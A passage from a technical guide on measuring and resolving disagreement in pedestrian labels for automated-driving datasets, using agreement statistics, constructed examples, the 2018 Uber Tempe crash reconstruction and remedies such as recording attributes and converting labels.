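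Once the table exists, the team can recalculate alpha for parts of it. In a collection of historical documents where labellers had marked headers, equations and other parts of the page, alpha was 0.91 overall but ranged from 0.99 for headers to 0.45 for equations. The same calculation for "pedestrian", "rider" and "sitting person" would show which class labellers disagree about most.

Agreement can also be calculated for each pair of labellers. In the document collection, one pair reached 0.95, while one member of that pair and a third labeller reached only 0.76. The researchers call groups with high internal agreement "schools of thought", and their members may well share a reading of the concept. Nassar and colleagues adapted a related measure for images, the change in alpha when one labeller's answers are left out. The labeller who agreed less with the others lowered the overall value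 by 0.02.

*KαLOS finds Consensus* offers two explanations for a labeller whose answers lower alpha. The answers may contain systematic noise, which may call for retraining, or the labeller may have interpreted the task differently. The coefficients can't distinguish between the two. In a study of conceptual uncertainty, this labeller may be the only one who has read the traffic code carefully, so removing their answers could remove the evidence of a different reading of the concept.

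KαLOS has had only limited testing. Nobody knows the true level of agreement in a real dataset, so the researchers tested it on artificial errors modelled on real ones. The scores fell steadily as they added more errors, as they should. The tests covered only box drawing and did not link the errors to what the images show, such as people hidden behind cars.

### How disagreement limits what a test can show

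Disagreement in the labels of a test set also limits how well a detector can score. In a constructed example, a team uses the 200 images from the beginning of this section as a test set, and tosses a coin for each image to choose between the developer's label and the regulator's. A detector that applies either reading perfectly will match all 180 labels on which the developer and regulator agree, and on average 10 of the other 20, so its expected score is 95 per cent. No detector can have a higher expected score, because nothing in the images predicts the coin tosses. If the requirement is 97 per cent, this test can't reliably show that a detector meets it.

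In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) estimate such a ceiling for real datasets. They define label convergence as the highest performance achievable when the test labels contradict each other. For LVIS, they used 5,000 images that two people had labelled independently. They treated one person's boxes as the correct answer and the other's as the output of a detector, switching the roles at random. They then calculated mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, which rises when a detector finds more objects, reports fewer false ones and places its boxes more accurately.

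On a scale from 0 to 100, the estimated ceiling for LVIS was between 62.6 and 67.5, and the best detector the two researchers considered scored 66.8 on the same images. They conclude that the labels, rather than the models, limit progress on this dataset. On a set of chest X-rays, the estimated ceiling was between 44 and 50 and the best model scored 31, so the labels were not yet the main obstacle there.

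These figures are estimates, and a detector can exceed them. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out that this can happen when most labellers follow the same convention, because a model can learn it and match most of the test labels. In the constructed example, if 90 per cent of the labels come from the regulator, a detector with the regulator's reading will match about 18 of the 20 disputed images and score 99 per cent, even though the disagreement about the concept is as large as before.

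Independent mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose two labellers each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no answers wrong, at random. They agree with each other on 82 per cent of the images, but a detector that is always right agrees with each of them on 90 per cent, so agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit on a detector's score. The range for LVIS is based on samples of 500 images. A range for all 5,000 would be narrower, around the average of 65.1, and the detector's 66.8 might lie above it.

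The choice of datasets also matters for a team that compares stakeholders' readings. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst gave no ceiling for two datasets whose images had been relabelled under different guidelines, partly because differences between two guidelines are not ambiguities within one. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a ceiling calculated from labellers who share a guide leaves out any conflict between that guide and, for example, the regulator's definition.

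### Why 0.67 and 0.8 are not safety limits

Researchers often judge a coefficient by fixed cut-offs. Nassar and colleagues describe an alpha of 0.67 as a benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 or more as very good. *KαLOS finds Consensus* calls 0.8 near-perfect, 0.6 substantial and 0.4 moderate. An assessor may be tempted to use one of these numbers as the acceptance limit for a concept.

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the figure of 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, a method in which researchers sort texts or pictures into categories and then look for correlations. Krippendorff observed that correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Researchers in computational linguistics later adopted the number for classifier training data. Neither use concerns how many people a vehicle may fail to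 recognise.

Reidsma and Carletta also tested how useful the cut-off is for machine learning. They generated 3,000 artificial examples whose correct labels they knew, and simulated people who made errors when labelling them. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest, once against the simulated people's labels and once against the correct ones.

When the errors in the simulated labels were random, the network learned to ignore them and scored higher against the correct labels than against the faulty ones. When the simulated labellers used one label too often, the network learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels also overused it, the network's measured accuracy could be higher than its real accuracy. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this happened even with a kappa above 0.8. The simulation had only one input feature and five labels,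 so its numbers don't transfer to road images. The same effect still applies to them, since labellers who call everyone on wheels a "rider" also use one label too often.

A team can also pass a cut-off without improving the definition. If it adds another 176 clear images to the constructed set of 200, with the same mix of pedestrians and other objects, alpha rises from 0.78 to 0.88, even though the definition is the same and the developer and the regulator still disagree about the same 20 images.

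Alpha can be high even when two readings disagree about every member of a rare group. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 objects, of which about half are pedestrians and 90 are wheelchair users. The regulator's reading counts all 90 as pedestrians and the developer's counts none of them, but the two agree about everything else. Alpha is then 0.98, which is excellent agreement by any of the usual cut-offs, but the regulator and the developer still disagree about whether the system must treat a wheelchair user as a pedestrian.

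A low coefficient can also be harmless. For example, two labellers might sort 100 people on foot into "adult" and "construction worker", agreeing on 30 adults and 30 workers and disagreeing about the other 40, with 20 in each direction. Alpha would be 0.20, far below every cut-off. But if both classes become "pedestrian" before training, as they do in the nuScenes benchmark, the labellers agree completely on the class that the detector learns. Reidsma and Carletta repeat Krippendorff's advice to test reliability for the "distinctions that matter", which for a vehicle are those that change what it does.

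## Telling an unclear definition from poor visibility and mistakes

If 6 of 11 labellers call an object a pedestrian and the other 5 do not, the ambiguity score is 0.91, whether the object is a man on a kick scooter in full daylight or a dark shape beside a parked van. The team has to find out why the labellers disagree before choosing a remedy. A clearer definition would help with the man on the scooter but not with the dark shape, which needs a better recording. Neither remedy would prevent mistakes, such as a tired labeller clicking the wrong class.

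For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of labelling projects, mostly involving text. They trace bad labels to five sources. Two of these, the labellers' personal values and their identity, matter most in subjective tasks. The other three broadly match the causes of labelling uncertainty that Czarnecki and Salay list. Harvey and colleagues call a gap in the instructions "ambiguity" and a gap in the data "impossibility", whereas Schwirten and colleagues use "ambiguity" for both.

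Five tests help to separate the causes:

| Test | Unclear definition | Poor visibility | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a sharper image or the video | Disagreement persists | Disagreement falls | Stray answers continue |
| Repeat the object | Labellers repeat their answers but differ from each other | Labellers change their answers about objects that are hard to see | A labeller changes an answer about a clear object |
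| Read the reasons | Labellers describe the same thing but apply different criteria | Labellers describe different things or can't see enough | The reason doesn't fit the label |
| Compare groups with different documents | The groups give different answers | Every group is split in a similar way | Every group has a few stray answers |
| Change the guide | Disagreement falls for the cases that the change covers | Little changes | Little changes |

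### Showing more of the object

The team randomly splits the labellers into two equal groups and asks both the same question. One group sees a single frame, and the other sees a sharper image or a few seconds of video. In a constructed example with ten people in each group, a dark shape by a van gets 5 votes for "pedestrian" from the frame and 10 from the video, which shows a woman stepping out from behind the van. A man on a scooter gets 5 votes from each group, because the video doesn't settle whether "pedestrian" includes someone on a scooter.

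A team that already has soft labels can try a rough version of this test by grouping objects by size. Penquitt and colleagues counted the pedestrians missing from KITTI's labels at several heights, using probability cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8. In their counts outside the "don't care" regions, doubtful boxes, with a probability of at least 0.5 but below 0.8, made up 79 per cent of these missing pedestrians less than 25 pixels tall, 60 per cent of those between 25 and 40 pixels, and 54 per cent of taller ones. Doubt falls with size, as expected if poor visibility causes it. Darkness or crowding may explain the doubt that remains among the tallest boxes, so the team would have to look at the images before blaming the definition.

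Disagreement can also persist because the video doesn't show the important detail either. If the van hides the man's legs throughout, nobody sees the scooter. The team should ask labellers whether they could see the detail that the definition depends on.

People sometimes disagree even when they can see everything, because the definition needs a threshold. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), for example, people judging AI-generated videos had to decide how far a mattress must deflate to count as fully deflated. Deciding when a driver getting out of a car becomes a pedestrian requires a similar threshold.

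A better view can increase disagreement. In another constructed case, ten labellers see an upright figure 80 metres away and all choose "pedestrian". At 20 metres they notice a scooter, and five change to "rider". *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) found a possible sign of this effect in ratings of word similarity and online comment toxicity. Giving raters more context for every item increased average disagreement by about 2 per cent for words and 3.5 per cent for comments, but neither increase met the study's standard for statistical significance.

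Video can also change the question labellers answer. A man standing beside his bicycle in the chosen frame may have been riding it two seconds earlier. The instructions should tell labellers to judge his state in that frame, or some will label the whole journey.

### Repeating objects to catch slips

When labellers judge some objects twice, the team can compare how often they change their own answers with how often they disagree with each other. Suppose each labeller slips at random on 3 per cent of clear objects. One person's two answers will differ about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.03 × 0.97), and so will the answers of two different people. If labellers change 6 per cent of their own answers but disagree with each other on 40 per cent of the objects, slips explain only a small part of the disagreement.

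*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) compares how consistently people judge ambiguous images with how well they agree with each other. When people judged the same images again after five months, the correlation between their old and new answers was 0.788. Between different people it was about 0.67. Each person's own inconsistency therefore explains some of the disagreement between people, but the gap suggests that they also had lasting differences.

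Labellers who can't see an object clearly may guess differently each time, so only a changed answer about a clearly visible object is good evidence of a slip. An unchanged answer isn't always a considered reading, because the labeller may remember the first answer or repeat a mistake that came from misreading the guide. Over a long interval, the labeller's understanding of the concept may also change. Researchers have no agreed interval for repeats, and few ask labellers to repeat their work. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics reported how consistent labellers were with their own earlier answers.

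Without repeats, a team may be tempted to infer slips from the votes. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) usually treats a 4–1 split among five labellers as an error and a 3–2 split as a "soft" disagreement about a difficult case. In one image, a labeller almost certainly slipped by calling a pedestrian a bicycle and a bicycle a pedestrian, while the other four gave the opposite answers.

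A 4–1 split alone is much weaker evidence. If a fifth of all labellers hold a minority reading, 41 per cent of five-person panels will split 4–1 against it (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). The team can tell a minority reading from a random slip by showing the object to several new panels, because only the minority reading is likely to recur.

### Reading the recorded reasons

Labellers' written reasons can help distinguish causes of disagreement that look identical in the votes. One labeller might write "standing, so not a rider" about the man on the scooter, and another "on wheels, so a rider". Both saw the scooter but applied different criteria. If the first labeller had written "man walking" instead, she would probably have missed the scooter. A reason such as "on wheels, so a rider" beside the label "pedestrian" suggests that the labeller clicked the wrong label.

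In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how the sentences in 500 pairs relate to each other and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. They then judged whether their own and each other's explanations supported the labels. Fewer pairs had more than one label after people reviewed their own explanations, and fewer still after they reviewed each other's. The researchers conclude that disagreement often conceals errors.

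If a labeller rejects her own earlier answer, she has probably found a mistake. If she stands by it and her colleagues reject it, she may hold a different reading of the concept, so the team shouldn't delete her answer just because they outnumber her. People can also invent a respectable reason for an answer they gave out of habit, so the team should check whether a labeller applies the stated criterion to other objects. For example, someone who writes "standing, so not a rider" should also say that a woman standing on an electric scooter is not a rider.

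### Comparing groups that used different documents

If a share p of the answers about an object are yes, the probability that two answers drawn at random differ is

d = 2p(1 − p)

treating p as the probability of a yes in each draw. This is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when the votes are evenly split. The team calculates d for all the answers together, then for each group separately, and averages the results for the groups. That average is the disagreement within groups. Subtracting it from the total leaves the disagreement between groups, which for two groups of equal size is (p₁ − p₂)² / 2.

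The following constructed examples have ten people in each group:

| Object | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Total | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man on a kick scooter in daylight | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blurred figure | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cyclist at a junction at dusk | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Members of each group agree about the scooter rider, but the groups disagree with each other, so their documents conflict. Opinions on the blurred figure differ within each group and split the same way in every group, so the choice of document makes no difference.

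The cyclist is a case of both unclear definition and poor visibility. Group A's document calls anyone seated on a bicycle a rider, while group B's calls a cyclist who has stopped a pedestrian. In the poor light, some labellers can't tell whether he is seated or has stopped. Disagreement is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 within group A and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 within group B, which averages 0.30. Of all 20 people, 12 say yes, so total disagreement is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The total exceeds the average by 0.18, and this 38 per cent of the total comes from the difference between the groups. If a team only rewrote the documents to match, most of the disagreement would remain.

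Small groups can differ by chance. If everyone in two groups of ten tossed a coin to choose an answer, the groups would differ by at least four answers about 12 per cent of the time. To check a result, the team can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears. For the scooter rider, only 2 of the 184,756 possible arrangements separate the answers as completely as the observed result.

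This comparison also misses cases that neither document settles. If neither mentions scooters, the man may get 5 of 10 votes in each group, as the blurred figure does. To tell the two cases apart, the team then needs the labellers' reasons, or their choice between "I can't see enough" and "the document doesn't settle this".

### Changing the guide and measuring again

According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns language tasks, people can disagree about a clear item if the instructions are too imprecise or omit an edge case. Clearer instructions can fix this. To test whether they do, a team can add one sentence to the guide, such as "a person standing on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian", and give the same images to new labellers. If disagreement falls for scooter riders but not for other objects, the old wording was probably the cause. Fewer labellers should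 also answer "the document doesn't settle this". Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, likewise expects clarifying a category to change both agreement and how often people decline to answer.

Chen and Zhang's experiment gives some support for finding a cause by trying a remedy. Raters marked a range of acceptable ratings for each item instead of a single rating. A wide range showed that a rater was unsure, and ranges that didn't overlap showed that raters disagreed. Other participants discussed disputed items and wrote new guidelines.

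For the 10 per cent of items with the most disagreement between raters, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 per cent for words and 11.2 per cent for comments. For the 10 per cent that individual raters were least sure about, more context reduced their doubt by 21.4 per cent for words and 25.7 per cent for comments. Each remedy was meant to address one of these problems, and neither significantly reduced the other problem.

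Each of those tenths contained only five items, chosen for their extreme scores. Such scores tend to be less extreme when measured again, even if nothing else has changed. The other remedy in Chen and Zhang's experiment is a partial check on this effect. A team should have a second new group label the same images with the old guide, and attribute only the difference between the groups to the new sentence.

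Low disagreement after a revision doesn't prove that the guidelines are now clear. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines after a pilot with about 50 samples, then had five people label each sample. All five gave different labels in only about 1 per cent of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of the remaining disagreement. That figure rules out confusion, but it doesn't rule out two well-defined readings, because these would normally produce splits such as 3–2 rather than five different labels.

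### When the rule is clear but the foot is hidden

Schwirten and colleagues discuss a widely used rule for separating pedestrians from riders: anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. The rule settles the case of a person seated on a stopped bicycle, which most of the definitions compared earlier leave open. It also covers the man on the kick scooter, but the result is odd because he switches from rider to pedestrian and back with every push.

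The rule depends on where a person's feet are, which is often hard to see in a camera image. In the examples Schwirten and colleagues chose from EuroCity Persons, one person clearly has a foot on the ground and another clearly has both feet on the vehicle. In a third image, the foot on the ground is barely visible, and in a fourth, nobody can tell where the left foot is. Labellers who agree completely about the rule may still disagree about the last two people, because the uncertainty is now about what the image shows rather than what the concept means.

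In a constructed example, a team has 100 images of cyclists waiting at traffic lights, with their feet visible in 60. Without the rule, two labellers disagree about half of the 60 and half of the other 40, and sharper images don't help. With the rule, they disagree about 2 per cent of the 60 and still about half of the 40, so the overall rate falls from 50 to about 21 per cent. Sharper images of the 40 would now help, because the labellers know what to look for. Revising the guide can therefore change why labellers disagree about an image, so the team has to repeat the visibility test after each revision.

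Chen and Zhang found something similar with words. On the most disputed pairs, the new guidelines reduced disagreement but made individual raters less sure, perhaps because they had more to consider and no context to help them.

A guide could tell labellers to choose "rider" whenever they can't see both legs. They would then agree more often, but they still wouldn't know where the foot was, and some of their shared answers would be wrong. Schwirten and colleagues also warn that labellers can't remember all the rules in a very long guide. Extra rules can therefore replace disagreement about the concept with mistakes.

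### Perfect agreement on the wrong reading

The quantitative method fails most seriously when every labeller follows a guide that the regulator would reject, as in the earlier example of wheelchair users labelled as riders. The labellers all agree, so d is 0. Seeing the video doesn't change their labels, each labeller gives the same answer twice, and everyone cites the same clause. The concept therefore looks clear in every test that uses only this guide.

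Measurement theory distinguishes reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). Harvey and colleagues apply this distinction to labels, noting that labellers can agree while all misinterpreting the concept. Several of their interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement, because they thought others would not accept their labels without it. Training can make the problem worse if supervisors correct anyone who departs from the guide. In the car industry, Saeeda and colleagues were told that "every company follows their own guideline", so agreement within one supplier may not extend to another.

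The team can fix this by including a group that works from the regulator's text, or by asking someone who knows that text to label some of the unanimous objects without seeing the existing answers. A random sample is unlikely to be enough. In the earlier constructed dataset, 90 of 10,000 objects were wheelchair users, so a random check of 50 objects has only a 36 per cent chance of including at least one. The team should instead choose objects on which the definitions in the document comparison conflict.

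### Whether a majority vote can remove the disagreement

When labellers disagree because of slips, it is right to treat the disagreement as noise and accept the majority's answer, as some people do. If 11 labellers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong only about three times in 10,000.

When labellers read a concept differently, a majority vote shows which reading is more common among them. For example, if 60 per cent of a large workforce count scooter riders as pedestrians and a new panel of 11 judges each image, about 75 per cent of the panels will choose "pedestrian". Similar riders will therefore get different labels. Larger panels would make the labels more consistent, but the labels would still reflect whom the company hired, not what the regulator requires. If no labeller saw a foot, the vote can only give their most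 common guess about it.

Mushkani answers the objection by distinguishing disagreement about the boundaries of a category from disagreement about visual evidence recoverable from the image. Either can lower agreement, and a single majority label hides both. In the study, 12 people from community organisations described 100 Montreal street scenes under 30 categories, including subjective ones such as overall impression. Agreement varied between the categories, and AI models tended to match the majority better where people agreed more.

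The distinction is sound, but that pattern is weak evidence against the objection, because random errors in the labels would also lower people's agreement with each other and the models' agreement with the majority. Each image had only one to three sets of answers, too few to separate the causes. A result like the one in the constructed scooter example, where the answers change with the document, would answer the objection better, because random mistakes would not depend on which document a labeller had read.

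Treating all disagreement as noise can also harm the labellers. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who assumed that low agreement meant errors, rejected the work of many people and didn't pay them. If the guide was unclear, new labellers using it will disagree about the same objects.

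## Choosing which differences to resolve, and how

By this stage a team may have a list of 30 or 40 cases that people classify differently, each with a probable cause. Resolving all of them could take months and fill the labelling guide with rules that labellers rarely need. The team can rank the cases by whether the vehicle would act differently under the competing readings, how often each case occurs, and how much harm an error could do.

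### Comparing what the vehicle would do

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules, such as how far to stay behind the car in front, that determine which actions are safe in a given situation. In his slides, Czarnecki writes Safe(s) for the set of safe actions when the world is in state s. If the system perceives s′ instead of s, the mistake is irrelevant to safety as long as Safe(s) = Safe(s′). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test based on the same idea. The tester compares the set of safe actions for the world as the system perceives it with the set for a reference description of the same scene.

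A team can also compare readings this way. In a hypothetical example, a man on a kick scooter is 8 metres from a car's path and heading towards it, and the car needs 2.5 seconds to pass. If the planning software treats him as a pedestrian moving at 1.3 metres per second, the nuScenes average, he can cover about 3 metres in that time, so the car may continue. If it treats him as a rider moving at 4 metres per second, he can cover 10 metres, so the car has to slow down.

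The result reverses if the man is waiting at the edge of the lane. Software that predicts riders will follow the lane would let the car pass close to him, while software that predicts pedestrians will step out would slow the car down. Neither class is always the cautious choice, so the team has to compare the readings in several situations.

If the safe actions are the same under each reading in every situation the team tries, the case can wait. This will often be true of a dispute over whether a man in a high-visibility vest is an "adult" or a "construction worker". But the result depends on the planning software, so the team should repeat the comparison whenever that software changes.

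### Estimating frequency and harm

The test-drive recordings show how often a case occurs, but a rare case may not appear in them. If none of n randomly chosen people is a wheelchair user, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 people, that is 3 in 10,000. A case that is rare for one car can also be common across a fleet. If a car meets it once in 100,000 kilometres, 1,000 cars that each drive 20,000 kilometres a year will meet it about 200 times a year.

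The following ranking is constructed:

| Case | Would the vehicle act differently? | Encounters per 100,000 km | Worst likely result of an error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user crossing the road | Yes, one reading doesn't require the system to detect them | 2 | The car hits a person at speed | 1 |
| Man on a moving kick scooter | Yes, in some situations | 40 | The car hits a person at speed | 2 |
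| Person on a poster | Yes, the car may brake for no reason | 60 | Another car hits it from behind | 3 |
| "Adult" or "construction worker" | No | 150 | None | 4 |

The wheelchair user ranks first despite the low count, because under one reading every encounter is dangerous. The scooter rider's class matters only in some encounters, and both readings require the system to detect him. A written reason for each rank is easier for others to check than frequency multiplied by a harm score, and the harm scores would be guesses.

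Past accidents are a poor guide to future harm. The records for one stretch of road in Tempe, Arizona, listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries over ten years. In 2018 an automated test car killed a woman there.

### What the car predicted in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car run by Uber's automated-driving division hit the woman as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system had perceived.

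The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It usually assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, although the system could predict that they would cross if it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians.

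| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between following that lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane beside the car |
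| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Is in the car's lane and fully in its path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was concerned about false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

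The question for the definition is what a pedestrian can do. According to the NTSB, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although test operators said they routinely met them. A requirement to consider these pedestrians would belong in a concept specification of the kind Czarnecki and Salay describe, which includes activity and dynamic state.

The changing classes look more like perception errors. No plausible reading of "vehicle" includes a woman pushing a bicycle. "Bicycle" is less clear, because a system that gives a person and a bicycle a single class needs a rule for choosing between them. But the NTSB does not attribute the error to such a rule in its account of the classification. The loss of her earlier positions, the delayed braking and the operator's inattention were problems of software design and supervision.

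A better prediction might have prevented the crash, even with the wrong class. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, judging by the recorded speeds. Within the system's normal braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, if the brakes responded at once. The system did not brake for her because it first predicted that the bicycle would stay still, and then that it would follow the next lane.

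Uber later changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere and kept a record of an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

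The case also shows why frequency alone shouldn't decide the ranking. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch in 24 hours, and a nearby event had probably raised the numbers. By comparison, about 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side.

### Comparing the remedies

Which remedy to use depends on the cause of the disagreement. The table compares eight remedies for cases that rank high enough to need one.

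| Remedy | Benefit | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rule | Labellers agree about a particular case | A new guide and some relabelling | The guide becomes too long to remember |
| Record attributes | Each stakeholder can derive their own class | More questions per object | The recording may not show an attribute |
| Merge classes | Disputes between the merged classes stop affecting the labels | Very little | The planning software loses information about movement |
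| Mark areas to ignore | Doubtful objects don't affect the score | Very little | The test no longer shows whether the system misses these people |
| Keep soft labels | The data preserve the disagreement | Several labellers per object | An average conceals two conflicting readings |
| Remove ambiguous data | The detector may report fewer false objects | A score for every object | Some groups of people lose more examples than others |
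| Convert labels between datasets | The team can train on more data | A conversion model or manual work | Conflicts between classes may remain |
| Report a broader class | The vehicle can act before anyone settles the class | More cautious driving | The broader class may omit a dangerous movement |

### When another rule is worth its place in the guide

When labellers can see an object clearly but have no instruction for labelling it, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the rule. Schwirten and colleagues recommend simple rules that cover the most important edge cases.

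A longer guide can cause enough slips to cancel out the benefit of a new rule. In a constructed example, a dataset has 10,000 people, 40 of them on kick scooters, and labellers give 20 of those 40 the wrong class under the reading the team has chosen. A new rule would correct all 20 labels. But if lengthening the guide raises the rate of slips among the other 9,960 people from 3 to 3.2 per cent, it adds about 20 wrong labels, and the total stays about the same.

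The rule may still be worthwhile, because the new slips are scattered over a large group in which most labels are right, while the old errors affected half of a small group. The team can also reduce how much labellers must remember by keeping common rules on a page or two and sending rare cases to a few specially trained labellers. It can use the ranking to help decide which rules belong on those pages. To check the result, the team should measure both mistakes on clear objects and agreement about scooter riders before and after the change.

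### Recording attributes for the man on the scooter

Giving each object a single class forces labellers to choose between readings. If they instead record the facts the readings depend on, software can derive a class for each stakeholder. For the man on the kick scooter, labellers would record that he is a real human, he is standing, his device is a kick scooter without a motor, he is moving, and neither foot is on the ground.

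| Definition or reading | Attribute that decides | Class derived |
|---|---|---|
| Czarnecki and Salay, if riders must be seated | Posture | Pedestrian |
| Czarnecki and Salay, if riders include anyone on wheels | Device | Not a pedestrian |
| ETSI vocabulary | Device | Not a pedestrian |
| EuroCity Persons | Device | Rider |
| nuScenes benchmark | Device | Void |
| California Vehicle Code | Device and its source of power | Pedestrian |
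| Rule that anyone with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian | Feet | Rider, until his next push |

For a woman on an electric scooter, only the recorded power source changes. The part of California's definition that covers human-powered transport no longer includes her, but the other six results stay the same. If a regulator amends a definition, the team can keep the labels and change the rule that derives the class, provided the labels already include the necessary attribute.

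Posture, device and movement have to be separate questions, since the man is both standing and riding. Each question should also have a "can't see" option, because a camera may not show whether a scooter has a motor.

Labelling takes less time if some questions are asked only about the people they apply to. Suppose a team has 100,000 people to label and each question takes 3 seconds. Asking five questions about every person would take about 417 hours. If the first question is whether the person is using or holding a device, and the team asks the other four only about the 5 per cent for whom the answer is yes, the work takes about 100 hours. This relies on labellers answering the first question correctly, so the team should also ask all five questions about a random sample of the remaining people.

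Attributes have borderline cases too. A wheeled suitcase could count as a device, and a man leaning on a saddle is neither clearly standing nor clearly sitting. These disputes matter less if none of the derived classes depends on them. A more serious mistake is to collect all the attributes and then train the detector only on "pedestrian" and "rider". The planning software then receives the same label for a slow wheelchair and a fast scooter. Training the detector to report the device and speed as well would give the planning software the information its predictions depend on.

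### Merging classes and converting datasets

Merging "pedestrian" and "rider" into "person" settles the scooter case for any function that only needs to detect whether there is someone to avoid. It can make path prediction worse, because people on foot move differently from people on bicycles. A team can use the merged class for emergency braking and keep the finer classes for prediction.

Merging classes from different datasets is harder, because the same name can cover different things. Uijlings, Mensink and Ferrari, in *The Missing Link*, distinguish four relations between labels:

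- Identity: both labels cover the same things.
- Parent and child: one label covers everything under the other, and more.
- Overlap: the labels share some objects, but each also covers objects that the other excludes.
- Part-of: one label covers a part of what the other covers, as "roof" does for "house".

In two large image datasets, COCO and ADE20k, the class "person" includes people on bicycles and motorcycles. Cityscapes excludes them from "person" because it has a separate class for riders. If a team merged the three classes by name, it would train its detector on two different definitions of "person".

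Uijlings and colleagues also tried to find such relations automatically. They took a model trained on one dataset, ran it on the labelled objects in another, and recorded which classes it chose. Combining these results with a dictionary of word relations scored between 0.74 and 0.83 for three pairs of datasets, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for the dictionary alone. The combined method is good enough to suggest which labels a person should check, but not to merge labels without review.

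The relation between two labels determines how much work it takes to convert one to the other. Software can replace a narrower label with the broader one that contains it, but the reverse requires someone to look at each object. CityPersons has a class for sitting people, whereas in EuroCity Persons someone sitting on a bench is labelled a pedestrian and someone in a wheelchair a rider. To convert CityPersons to the EuroCity Persons scheme, a labeller would have to check about 1,750 sitting people, which would take about five hours at 10 seconds each.

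Class names are only one source of conflict. Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*, describe four kinds of mismatch:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Class semantics | Waymo combines a bicycle and its rider in one box, while Cityscapes labels them separately |
| Annotation instructions | Waymo's boxes for construction vehicles include the hydraulic arm, while those in nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, leave it out |
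| Human-machine misalignment | Software labels people in computer-generated images who are too hidden for a human labeller to notice |
| Cross-modality labels | Flat boxes derived from three-dimensional ones may be too large |

Their method converts the labels of a source dataset to the style of a target dataset. One part of the model learns to draw boxes in the source's style, then draws them on the target's images. A second part compares these boxes with the target's real labels to learn how to adjust a box and whether the target's labellers would have marked the object at all. The researchers then apply this second part to the source's labels and train a detector on both datasets together.

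They measured the benefit in mean average precision (mAP), the same 0-to-100 detector score that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used, averaged over all classes. In four conversions between datasets, each tested with three types of detector, the method raised mAP by 1.88 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.97 to 3.56. Simpler methods sometimes did worse than leaving the labels unchanged.

The method would not help with the scooter rider, however, because Liao and colleagues assume that the class labels already match. Their model can move or delete a box labelled "rider" but can't change the label to "pedestrian". They also found that how closely the converted labels matched the target style did not reliably predict how well the detector performed. A team therefore has to train a detector to see whether a conversion worked, and should check the result for pedestrians separately, since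 an average over classes can hide a drop in performance on one of them.

### Ignoring or removing doubtful objects

An ignore region excludes an object from the score, so nobody has to choose its class. This is reasonable for a reflection in a window if braking for it does little harm. But if the region covers people whom the car must avoid, the test no longer checks whether the detector finds them. EuroCity Persons has this gap for people who are sitting or lying down. If stakeholders disagree about the class of wheelchair users, the team can instead score them as "person, class disputed", so that the detector still has to find them.

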